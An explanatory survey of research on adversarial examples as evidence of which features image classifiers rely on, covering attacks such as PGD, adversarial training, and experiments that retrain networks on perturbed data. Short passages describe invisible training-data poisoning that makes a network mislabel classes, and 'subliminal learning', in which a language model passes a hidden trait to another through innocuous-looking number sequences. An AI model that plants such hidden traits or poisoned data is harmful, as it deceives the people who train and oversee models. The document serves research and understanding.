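# Adversarial Inputs as Probes of the Features Models Rely On

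## Adversarial inputs, features, and what it means for a model to rely on one

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still get it right. In the usual case, an image classifier (a program trained to name what a picture shows) labels a photograph correctly. An attacker then changes the pixels by amounts too small to see, and the classifier gives a different label with high confidence. Adversarial examples belong to a wider class of optimized inputs, which people find by searching for an input that makes a model produce a chosen output or a chosen pattern of internal activity. Natural inputs are ordinary ones, such as unaltered photographs or text that somebody wrote.

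Most research on adversarial examples treats them as a security problem, but a smaller line of work uses them to study what models rely on. If a faint pattern flips a model's answer, the model may have been using that pattern all along. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, holds that adversarial examples are more than loopholes and reflect how a network reaches its decisions. Inferring from a flipped answer that the model relies on the pattern combines several claims that need different evidence.

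### Discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in deep neural networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". For every image they tried, they found a near-identical copy that the network misclassified. They altered a random selection of photos that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the day, had labeled correctly, and it then labeled them "ostrich". Random noise was much less effective. Accuracy on handwritten digits was still 51% under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large brought it to zero.

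Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples are specific to one network. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained separate networks on each. They then made adversarial examples for a network trained on the first half and tested the other networks on them. A network of a different size, trained on the same half, got 26.2% of them wrong. A network trained on the other half got 5.9% wrong, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same strength. When they enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), the two error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still caused under 3%. Adversarial examples are said to transfer when they fool a model they were not made for. Transfer between the two halves was weak with the smaller perturbations, but overfitting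 to one training set cannot easily explain it.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple arithmetic explanation for adversarial inputs. Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying each of its $n$ pixel values by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker who moves every pixel by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, changes the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. This change grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for this attack to work on them too, and showed that one step is usually enough. The attacker computes the gradient, which measures how the error responds to each pixel, and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction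 that increases the error. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, one of their digit networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

The same account also explains transfer, where an adversarial example made for one model fools another. Models trained on the same task end up with similar weights, so an input change aligned with one model's weights is roughly aligned with another's. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they picked the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

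The linear explanation has needed revision. Many networks are exactly linear only within small regions of the input space, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial copy lie in different regions, and that moving in the direction of attack crosses more boundaries than moving in a random direction. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues defend a milder version, in which networks are approximately linear near a typical image except in a few sharply curved directions. This version seems right, since attacks that follow the gradient would otherwise fail. But it leaves open whether the weights correspond to anything real in the data.

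### Attacks and defenses as optimization problems

In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. For an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier $f$ and a target label $t$, Szegedy and his co-authors looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that does the job:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=t, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m.$$

Later work more often fixes the permitted size beforehand and looks for the most effective change within it:

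$$x_{adv} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} L(x',t).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the error score that training reduces. It is low when the model assigns high probability to $t$. The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the change. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, $\epsilon$ caps the change to any single pixel. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, it caps the Euclidean length of the change, so an attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over many.

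The standard method of attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of their work on defenses. In its untargeted form, where any error will do, each step is

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y)\right).$$

PGD starts at the image or at a random point near it, finds which direction for each pixel raises the loss on the true label $y$, and moves every pixel a short distance $\alpha$ that way. It then applies $\Pi$, which returns the result to the nearest point in the permitted set $x+S$, and repeats. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, $\Pi$ clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with $t$ and subtracts the step. Mądry and colleagues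 ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different places but with nearly the same loss, and the researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a defense. At each step of training, one attacks the current model and then adjusts the model to give the correct labels on the results:

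$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training. A model trained this way is called robust because small perturbations fool it less often, though it is not immune. In 2017, the best networks Mądry's team trained kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, under the team's strongest attacks.

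Small perturbations are only one form of optimized input. A search can also build a whole image from noise, without having to stay close to an original. It can fill a patch, a small region of a picture where the pixels may change by any amount while the rest stays fixed. For a language model, it can assemble a string of tokens, the words and word fragments the model processes. Tokens can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the search has to swap one token for another.

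Goodfellow and his co-authors fed 10,000 images of random noise to a digit classifier, and it assigned 98.35% of them to some digit with a probability above one half. They suspected that the rich geometric structure in other researchers' "fooling images" came from the procedures used to search for them. If so, anyone who studies that structure to learn about the network is partly studying the search procedure.

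### Useful features and fragile ones

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that attacks succeed because they tamper with patterns that really do predict the label. To make this precise, they define a feature as any function $f$ that takes an input and returns a number. How furry an image looks is a feature, and so is a faint arrangement of pixels for which people have no word. They scale every feature to have mean zero and variance one, and consider a task with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label on natural inputs, that is, if for some $\rho > 0$

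$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho.$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after an attacker has done the worst possible thing to each input within the permitted set of perturbations $\Delta(x)$, so that for some $\gamma > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition with $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. It helps on natural inputs, but an attacker can reverse it within the budget.

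Ordinary training rewards a feature only for being useful, so it does not favor a tail or a pair of ears over a pattern invisible to people that predicts equally well. The same feature may also be robust under one perturbation budget and non-robust under another. People choose the budget so that it allows only changes they do not notice, which is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability a human-centric phenomenon.

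The definitions also have a loophole, which the authors acknowledge. The sum of a robust feature that predicts the label and a fragile quantity that predicts nothing can qualify as a useful, non-robust feature. They argue that their retraining experiments, in which new models learn from adversarial perturbations alone, rule this out for the features they study.

### A worked example

The definitions grew out of an artificial task that Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues devised in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). The label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. Each input contains one strong signal, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise, and 10,000 weak signals. Each weak signal is drawn at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the label.

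Guessing the label from the sign of a single weak signal gives 51.2% accuracy, barely better than chance. Averaging 10,000 independent draws leaves the mean at 0.03 but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01, which puts the mean three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. The average therefore has the right sign about 99.9% of the time, making it much more accurate than the strong signal.

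An attacker who can change each number in the input by at most 0.06 can shift every weak signal against the label, moving its mean from 0.03 to −0.03 times the label. The average of the weak signals is then three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and its accuracy drops to about 0.1%. The strong signal is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign.

| Feature | Accuracy on natural inputs | Accuracy after the shift | Correlation with label, natural | Correlation after the shift |
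|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signal | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| One weak signal | 51.2% | 48.8% | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of 10,000 weak signals | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.95 | −0.95 |

The last two columns apply the formulas for useful and robustly useful features. By those formulas, the average is the most useful feature in the table, and it is non-robust.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier for this task that is wrong on a fraction $\delta$ of natural inputs can be right on at most $19\delta$ of attacked ones, so 99% accuracy on natural inputs means at most 19% under attack. They also show that when the weak signals are slightly stronger (a mean of 0.04 here), ordinary training of a standard linear classifier yields over 99% accuracy on natural inputs and under 1% under attack. Adversarial training yields a classifier with 95% accuracy on both, which is the accuracy achievable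 using the strong signal alone.

Adversarial inputs also transfer between models in this example. Any classifier trained in the ordinary way on this task will rely on the weak signals, so the same shift fools all of them. The example doesn't establish how far this holds for photographs. It assumes that the weak signals are genuine, but Tsipras and his co-authors note that when training data are limited, a model can also learn brittle features from noise.

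### Feature directions and how to remove them

Researchers who study the inside of networks often use "feature" for something in the model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several such uses, including single neurons and directions in activation space. A layer's activations are the list of numbers it computes for a given input, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) connects the two senses of the word by treating a feature as a pattern in the input that the layer encodes along a certain direction. A single number, $f(x)$, measures how strongly the pattern is present, and that number is again a function of the input. The direction is best called a feature direction, to keep the two senses apart. A layer may encode more features than it has dimensions, in which case the directions overlap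 (superposition). Some features have no single direction. For example, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that language models encode the days of the week in a circle.

Finding a feature direction shows that the information is present. It does not show that the model uses it, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, urge care about what one concludes from mere presence. Direction ablation goes further. For activations $a$ and a direction $r$ of length one, it replaces $a$ with

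$$a' = a - (a \cdot r)\,r,$$

which deletes the component along $r$ and leaves everything else alone. If the behavior then breaks down, it depended on that component.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) did this with sentiment in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They used five methods to look for a direction separating positive from negative words, and got similar directions from all five. The simplest method was to subtract the average activations for negative words from the average for positive ones. The researchers then took real film reviews that the language model Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%, and ablated the sentiment direction at every token and layer. Accuracy fell to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

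The random directions matter because ablation itself can damage a model. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that ablation is not guaranteed to produce meaningful activations, and reports that one model's output became nonsensical after the procedure.

### Sensitivity, reliance and regularity

When an optimized input changes a model's output, someone might draw any of three conclusions about a feature. The first is that the model is sensitive to the feature, meaning that changing the feature changes the output. The second is that the model relies on the feature, meaning that it uses the feature to handle natural inputs. The third is that the feature is a real regularity in the data, one that would predict the label in new examples. All three are true of the average in the task with the weak signals, but in general some can be true while others are false.

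If a corner pixel is blank in every image used to train a digit classifier, training never adjusts the weight on that pixel, so the weight keeps its random initial value. If that value is large, brightening the corner changes the output, and an attack will exploit this. But the weight contributes nothing on natural digits, so the model is sensitive to the pixel without relying on it. A model can also rely on a coincidence in its training set, which does not help on new data. A robust model for the artificial task leaves 10,000 real regularities unused.

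An optimized input alone is evidence only that a model is sensitive to a feature. To show reliance, one must also remove the feature on natural inputs and measure how much performance drops, as Tigges and his co-authors did. Even this test is hard to do well, as a long dispute about image classifiers shows. Robert Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and found that classifiers tended to follow the texture and people the shape. Many readers concluded that classifiers rely on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues objected that a classifier may follow one of two conflicting cues because it is more salient, and they tested reliance by suppressing one kind of information at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they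 shuffled small patches of the image to destroy local shape.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, replied that shuffling may destroy more of what distinguishes one category from another, for any observer, than suppressing texture does. They estimated this loss separately and compared suppressions that did equal damage. All five networks of this type then lost more accuracy when texture was suppressed than when shape was. But they had also replaced shuffling with a gentler distortion, and even before matching, the networks kept slightly less of their accuracy on average in the texture test (68%) than in the shape test (72%). The choice of distortion may therefore account for part of the reversal, and neither result settles which cue these networks rely on.

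A model can be sensitive to things that predict nothing, so evidence that a feature is a real regularity has to come from outside the model under attack. Ilyas and his co-authors cite Preetum Nakkiran's construction of adversarial examples that fool their target without exploiting any non-robust feature. A new model trained on these examples therefore learns nothing that carries over to natural images.

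## Training new models on adversarial perturbations alone

Ilyas and colleagues looked for evidence outside the attacked model by training a second one. If a perturbation toward "cat" contains a pattern associated with real cats, a new network should be able to learn about cats from it, even when the perturbation is added to a photograph of a bird. If the perturbation only exploits a quirk of the attacked network, the new network should learn nothing useful from it.

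### Two sets of wrong labels

They first trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. For each training image, they picked a target class and ran 100 steps of PGD to make the classifier assign the image to that class. They stored the altered image with the target as its label. Then they trained a new network in the ordinary way on the altered images alone and tested it on the original test images with their true labels.

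Each perturbation had an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so a perturbation of norm 0.5 spread evenly over them changes each by about 0.009, or a little over two of the 256 brightness levels. A person looking at a perturbed image of a bird still sees a bird, so the training label "cat" looks like a mistake.

The researchers built two such sets. For the random-target set, they drew each target at random from all the classes. For the fixed-target set, they used the next class on the list as the target, so every bird was labelled "cat" and every deer was labelled "dog". They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on unaltered test images.

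| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-target set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret than those for Restricted ImageNet. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, but the right baseline for Restricted ImageNet is less obvious because "dog" covers 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories that make up the nine classes. If every category has the same number of test images, a program that always answers "dog" is right about 58% of the time. The altered labels don't push a network toward that answer, though, because random targets make all nine labels equally common, and in the fixed-target set the dogs' large share of the images is labeled as another class.

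Ilyas and his co-authors chose their training settings by trying many combinations, so there is some risk that they fitted the settings to the test images. As a safeguard, they also tested on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images collected by other researchers, and got 55% for the random-target set and 44% for the fixed-target set. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%. Compared with the original CIFAR-10 results, the random-target figure was close, and the fixed-target figure was ten points lower but still far above chance.

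### Why the fixed-target set is the harder test

In the random-target set, a photograph of a bird is as likely to be labeled "truck" as "bird". What a person sees in the picture therefore neither helps the network predict the training label nor misleads it, and only the perturbation is predictive.

In the fixed-target set, the visible content predicts the training label perfectly, because every picture of a bird has the label "cat". A network could fit the whole set by learning to recognize birds and call them cats, and it would then get nearly every clean test image wrong. For a task with two labels, where $t$ is the assigned label, the construction aims for

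$$\mathbb{E}\left[t \cdot f(x_{adv})\right] \begin{cases} > 0 & \text{if } f \text{ is useful but non-robust,} \\ < 0 & \text{if } f \text{ is robustly useful.} \end{cases}$$

A network can beat chance on clean images only by learning from the features in the upper line, even though the features in the lower line fit the training set just as well.

Ilyas and colleagues checked which cue their fixed-target network had learned by also scoring it against the shifted labels. Its predictions matched the true label on 43.7% of test images and the shifted label on 16.2%. As a control, they made another fixed-target set by attacking a robust model, which small perturbations barely affect. A network trained on that set matched the true label on only 5.8% of test images and the shifted label on 65.5%. So when the perturbations carry little information, the new network learns from the visible content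 instead, as expected.

The researchers took the first pair of numbers as a sign that networks can prefer non-robust features to robust ones, but Nakkiran (2019) found that this preference depended on the attack. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, he built fixed-target sets with larger budgets and a smaller network. With an $\ell_2$ attack, his new network matched the true label on 33.2% of test images and the shifted label on 27.3%. With an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the order reversed, to 23.7% and 40.4%. The perturbations taught the network something useful both times, since visible content alone would have pushed true-label accuracy below 10%.

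The fixed-target set also closes the loophole in the definition of a non-robust feature. When a feature is the sum of a robust, predictive part and a fragile, useless part, an attacker can reverse the useless part but not the predictive one. The predictive part still indicates the original class, so a network trained on the set would learn to associate it with the wrong label and fail on clean images.

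Nakkiran showed a security risk by renaming the labels. Suppose someone perturbs every bird toward "cat", every cat toward "deer", and so on around the list, but leaves all the labels correct. By symmetry, a network trained on these images will tend to call a clean cat a bird. Based on the original results, it would make such shifted errors 43.7% of the time, even though a person inspecting the training set would find no wrong labels or visibly altered pictures.

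### World 1 and World 2

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, describe the question as a choice between two worlds. In World 1, a model gives weight to something that has no bearing on natural images, and an attacker exploits the flaw. Better training methods with less overfitting might then make adversarial examples go away. In World 2, the attacker reverses features that help the model classify natural images correctly, so even a model with no bugs would have adversarial examples, as long as it uses every feature that predicts the label.

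Retraining is supposed to distinguish the worlds. A World 1 classifier might put a large weight on a quantity unrelated to the label in natural images. An attacker could then raise that quantity slightly to make the classifier output "cat", or lower it slightly to make it output "dog". A new network trained on the resulting images would learn to rely on the quantity, and would do no better than chance on clean images. The actual networks did much better than chance, so Engstrom and colleagues conclude that World 1 cannot be the whole explanation.

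Nakkiran argues that some adversarial examples exploit useful features of the data, while others are just bugs in the model. As evidence, he constructs adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues, who proposed the features explanation, agree that both kinds exist. They also do not claim that adversarial examples come purely from the data, since a dataset may contain a useful non-robust feature that only some architectures can learn.

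Retraining provides more evidence of regularity than of sensitivity or reliance. The attack already shows that the original classifier is sensitive to whatever the perturbation changes. The new network's accuracy on unseen photographs suggests that part of what changes predicts the label. It is reasonable to infer that the original classifier relies on that part for natural images, because ordinary training rewards any useful feature and this classifier responds to this one. But the experiment did not test this by removing the feature from natural images and measuring the drop in accuracy.

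### Leaks from visible features

A perturbation toward "cat" may also slightly strengthen the visible signs of a cat, and a new network might learn from that change. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can change by at most 0.1. The feature is robust because no attack can reverse its sign. When target labels are assigned at random, with "cat" counted as 1 and "dog" as −1, the feature is initially uncorrelated with the assigned label. The attack then moves the feature by 0.1 toward that label, which raises the correlation from 0 to 0.1.

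A simple classifier that sees only this feature will still learn a small positive weight for it, and any positive weight classifies every clean image correctly. A leak too weak to help much on the training set can therefore produce high accuracy on the test set. In the fixed-target set, the same feature starts with a correlation of −1 and the attack raises that only to −0.9, so the classifier learns a negative weight and gets every clean image wrong.

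In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the leak on CIFAR-10. He took the ten linear features of a robust linear classifier, one for each class, and trained a new linear classifier on the altered images using only those features. Its accuracy on clean images was 23.5% after training on the random-target set and 6.81% after training on the fixed-target set. The second figure is below chance, as we would expect from the example with cats and dogs.

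Goh gives these results as 23.5% "out of 88%" and 6.81% "out of 44%", but the two totals seem to come from different datasets. The 44% matches the fixed-target result for CIFAR-10, while the 88% matches the random-target result for Restricted ImageNet. The random-target result for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%. With that total, and counting only accuracy above the 10% that guessing gives, the leak could account for about 13 of 53 points, or a quarter, compared with about a sixth if the total were 88%.

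The estimate could be off in either direction. He calls it a weak lower bound because a deep network could pick up robust features that a linear one cannot. But he certified his features only against perturbations of size 0.25, half the budget used to make the images, so some of them may be less robust at the full budget. A control by Ilyas and colleagues suggests a leak of similar size. A new network trained on a random-target set they made by attacking a robust model still scored 25.2%, most likely because of visible features.

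Goh advises caution about the random-target result but considers the fixed-target result sound. Engstrom and his co-authors reply that they designed the fixed-target set partly with this problem in mind. Both sides therefore trust the fixed-target result more, which is the smaller of the two.

### Learning from another model's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labeled images even when they are unperturbed. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% accuracy on the test set. He then used it to relabel all 50,000 training images and discarded those it labeled correctly, leaving 18,768 unaltered images with wrong labels. A new network trained only on these scored 49.7% on the test set, higher than the network trained on the fixed-target set.

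Wallace's explanation is distillation, which means training one model to imitate another using its outputs. The wrong labels came from a trained model, so they carry information about how that model works, and adversarial examples carry the same kind of information. He also used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on these labeled pictures recognized 91% of real handwritten digits. This rose to 94.5% when he first matched the brightness and contrast of the clothing pictures to those of the digits.

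His smallest example is the most troubling for anyone who wants to infer features from a retrained model. He scattered 32 points in a square, gave each a random label, and trained a small network until it had memorized all of them. He then moved each point just far enough to change the network's answer, and trained a second network on the moved points with the wrong answers as labels. The second network gave 23 of the 32 original points their original labels. Random guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time. Since the labels were random, the perturbations could not contain any regularity in the data, and instead passed on the arbitrary labels the first network had memorized.

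Engstrom and colleagues accept the word "distillation" but deny that it is a rival explanation. Their new networks could have a different architecture from the one they attacked, so the weights could not be copied directly. Only features could pass to the new network, and if those features did not generalize, the new network would not generalize either. They read Wallace's main experiment the same way. A half-trained network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass as a frog. A new network that learns the association from this mistake will classify some real frogs correctly. They add that if any examples consistent with a model's predictions were enough to recover the model, new networks could also learn from Nakkiran's non-transferring examples.

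This reply seems right about CIFAR-10, where the test photographs were new to both networks, but in the example with 32 points, Wallace tested on points that the first network had memorized. In Wallace's dataset, the information about the model is in the choice of labels, whereas in the fixed-target set a rule assigns the labels independently of the model, so this information can enter only through the pixels. His experiments show that learning from errors is a broader phenomenon than learning from adversarial perturbations, but they do not show that the perturbations contain no information. They also show that a perturbation reflects what a particular network responds to, and that researchers must still check how much of this applies to new data.

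Language models can also pass traits to other models through data that looks meaningless. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which Cloud and co-authors told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue number sequences. Although the sequences contain no references to cats, a "student" model trained further on them sometimes picks up the obsession and answers a question about its favorite animal with enthusiasm for cats. The paper reports that Cloud's team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also showed it in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

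Subliminal learning resembles the retraining experiments in that one model's behavior reaches another through data in which a person finds no trace of it. But the two differ in ways that limit the comparison. PGD searches for perturbations that push a model toward an answer, whereas the teacher generates number sequences without any such search. The student also starts as a fully trained language model, while the new image classifiers started from random weights. Ilyas and his co-authors could test what their networks had learned against true labels on new data, but a preference for cats has no true label to test against. Subliminal learning is therefore evidence that models can pass on hidden information, but not that the information describes anything outside the teacher.

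### A geometric explanation

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) explains the retraining result without robust or non-robust features. It starts from the premise that natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, on or near a surface (a manifold) with perhaps a tenth or a hundredth as many dimensions as there are pixels. A classifier's decision boundary divides the whole space, but the classifier is trained only on images on or near this surface.

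According to Shamir and colleagues, training first pulls the decision boundary close to the surface where natural images lie. It then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary, so that the boundary passes just below the cat images and just above the images of the other class, guacamole in their example. An attacker can then make the model classify a cat as guacamole by moving the image a short way down, off the surface. This direction is almost perpendicular to every direction in which natural images differ from one another, so the perturbation looks like noise rather than guacamole.

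If the surface is at height 0, the boundary passes at height $-\epsilon$ under the cats and $+\epsilon$ over the guacamoles, where $\epsilon$ is the depth of a dimple. The attacker moves each cat down to $-2\epsilon$ and labels it "guacamole", and moves each guacamole up to $+2\epsilon$ and labels it "cat". A new network trains on the moved images only. Its boundary follows the new, warped surface with its own dimples, passing $\epsilon$ below the images labeled "cat" and $\epsilon$ above those labeled "guacamole". The new boundary is therefore at $+\epsilon$ where the guacamoles used to be and $-\epsilon$ where the cats used to be, matching the first network's boundary, so clean cats at height 0 are on the cat side.

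The labels alone do not guarantee this outcome. A flat boundary at height 0 would also separate the moved images perfectly, since everything labeled "cat" is above it and everything labeled "guacamole" is below. Clean images would then lie exactly on the boundary, and the new network would have no basis for classifying them. The explanation therefore depends on the claim that boundaries first cling to the data and then dimple. Shamir and his co-authors observed this in small artificial examples with two or three dimensions.

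They say that their account does not necessarily contradict the one based on features, and it can hardly do so under the definitions Ilyas and his co-authors use. An image's height above the dimpled boundary is a function of the input that is positive for natural cats and negative for natural guacamoles, and a small perturbation reverses its sign. It therefore meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, even though natural images all lie on the same surface and differ only in their position on it. Nakkiran objects more generally that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all natural data, which he thinks makes the definition vacuous. If so, good accuracy after retraining does not establish that natural photographs contain a faint cat pattern separate from the visible one. Another proposal attributes the perturbations to superposition inside the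 network.

### A theory of learning from perturbations

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out mathematically what a perturbation contains in a simplified network. The network has one hidden layer, chooses between labels $+1$ and $-1$, and trains for an unlimited time on $N$ images that are nearly orthogonal, meaning that no two of them have much in common. An earlier theorem shows that such a network ends up with a linear decision boundary. Its answer for an image $z$ is the sign of

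$$f_{bdy}(z) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n y_n \langle x_n, z \rangle,$$

where $\langle x_n, z \rangle$ measures how similar $z$ is to the training image $x_n$ and the weights $\lambda_n$ are positive. Each training image in effect votes for its own label, in proportion to its similarity to $z$. The best attack toward a target label $t$ within an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$ then adds

$$\eta = \epsilon\, t\, \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k}{\left\|\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k\right\|}.$$

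The perturbation is a weighted sum of training images, with one class added and the other subtracted, scaled down to stay within the allowed size. It looks like noise because so many images overlap in it.

When a new network trains on the perturbed images with the assigned labels $t_n$, its boundary has two parts:

$$\frac{\sum_n \lambda^{adv}_n t_n \langle x_n, z \rangle}{\sum_n \lambda^{adv}_n} \;+\; \epsilon\,\frac{f_{bdy}(z)}{\left\|\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n\right\|}.$$

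The left part comes from the visible content and its wrong labels, and the right part is the original network's boundary, which the perturbations reproduce. If the assigned labels are random, the contributions to the left part mostly cancel. For a test image that slightly resembles many training images, the left part shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ as the training set grows, while the right part shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. With enough training images, the new network therefore makes the same predictions as the original, except on test images that closely resemble a few training images and little else.

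Fixed targets are harder for the theory to explain, and they are also harder for the network. In a simple case, the assigned label is always the opposite of the true one, the images are exactly orthogonal and of equal length $R$, and all the weights are equal. The two parts are then the same function with opposite signs, and the part that gives the correct label outweighs the other only if $\epsilon$ exceeds $R/\sqrt{N}$. The theorem requires $\epsilon$ to be below that value, so the new network should learn the wrong labels in this case. Kumano and colleagues cover flipped labels only by also assuming that standard classifiers concentrate on non-robust features. Their main theorem therefore accounts for the random-target result, which is the one open to Goh's objection, but explains the stronger fixed-target result less well.

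They also analyze perturbations placed on random noise instead of photographs, so that the background contains no useful cues, and report that networks trained on these classify natural images accurately without having seen any. A follow-up, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), drops the requirement that images be nearly orthogonal. It proves that, for wide two-layer networks and any data distribution, perturbations contain enough information about the classes to learn from. In both settings, information about the classes is not the same as non-robust features. The sum of training images contains whatever the images contain, visible or not, and the earlier paper explicitly leaves open whether the features in a perturbation are robust.

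### Filtering the training data instead

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to do the reverse and build a training set without the non-robust features. They treated the activations in a robust model's last layer before the output as the features it uses. For each training image $x$, they started from an unrelated training image and changed it over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations as $x$, then gave it the label of $x$. Whatever remained of the starting image had no connection with that label, so only features that the robust model uses should still have been predictive.

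They called this the robust dataset. As a control, they made a "non-robust dataset" in the same way but matched the activations of a standard model. Its images mostly still look like the starting images, so their labels seem wrong to a person. They then trained new networks on each dataset without adversarial training and attacked them with $\ell_2$ perturbations of two sizes.

| Training | Clean CIFAR-10 images | Attack with $\epsilon = 0.25$ | Attack with $\epsilon = 0.5$ |
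|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from about 4% to 48%. The team concluded that adversarial vulnerability is partly a property of the dataset. Engstrom and colleagues later used the result to argue against explanations that attribute the vulnerability entirely to some part of the training method, since the same method produced a fairly robust network when the images changed.

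Networks trained on the robust dataset have proved less robust in later tests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested such networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks that is more reliable than PGD. The networks kept about 19% accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, and about 12% when each pixel value could change by up to 4/255. Without data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training pictures), accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack was only 8%. Crawford and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8/255. An adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy, while networks trained on the robust and non-robust datasets each kept 2.0%.

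Li and colleagues, who also tried training methods that use no labels, conclude that the robust dataset gives a false sense of robustness. But much of the decline in the later tests comes from larger budgets, not better attacks. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 19%, compared with 22% under the original PGD attack. A change of 8/255 to every pixel value has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.7, more than three times that budget. At 3/255, Crawford and her co-authors measured 42.2% accuracy for training on the robust dataset, compared with 83.2% for adversarial training and 3.7% for an ordinary network. So the dataset makes networks more robust against small perturbations, but it never made them nearly as robust as the model it came from, and the advantage disappears as the budget grows.

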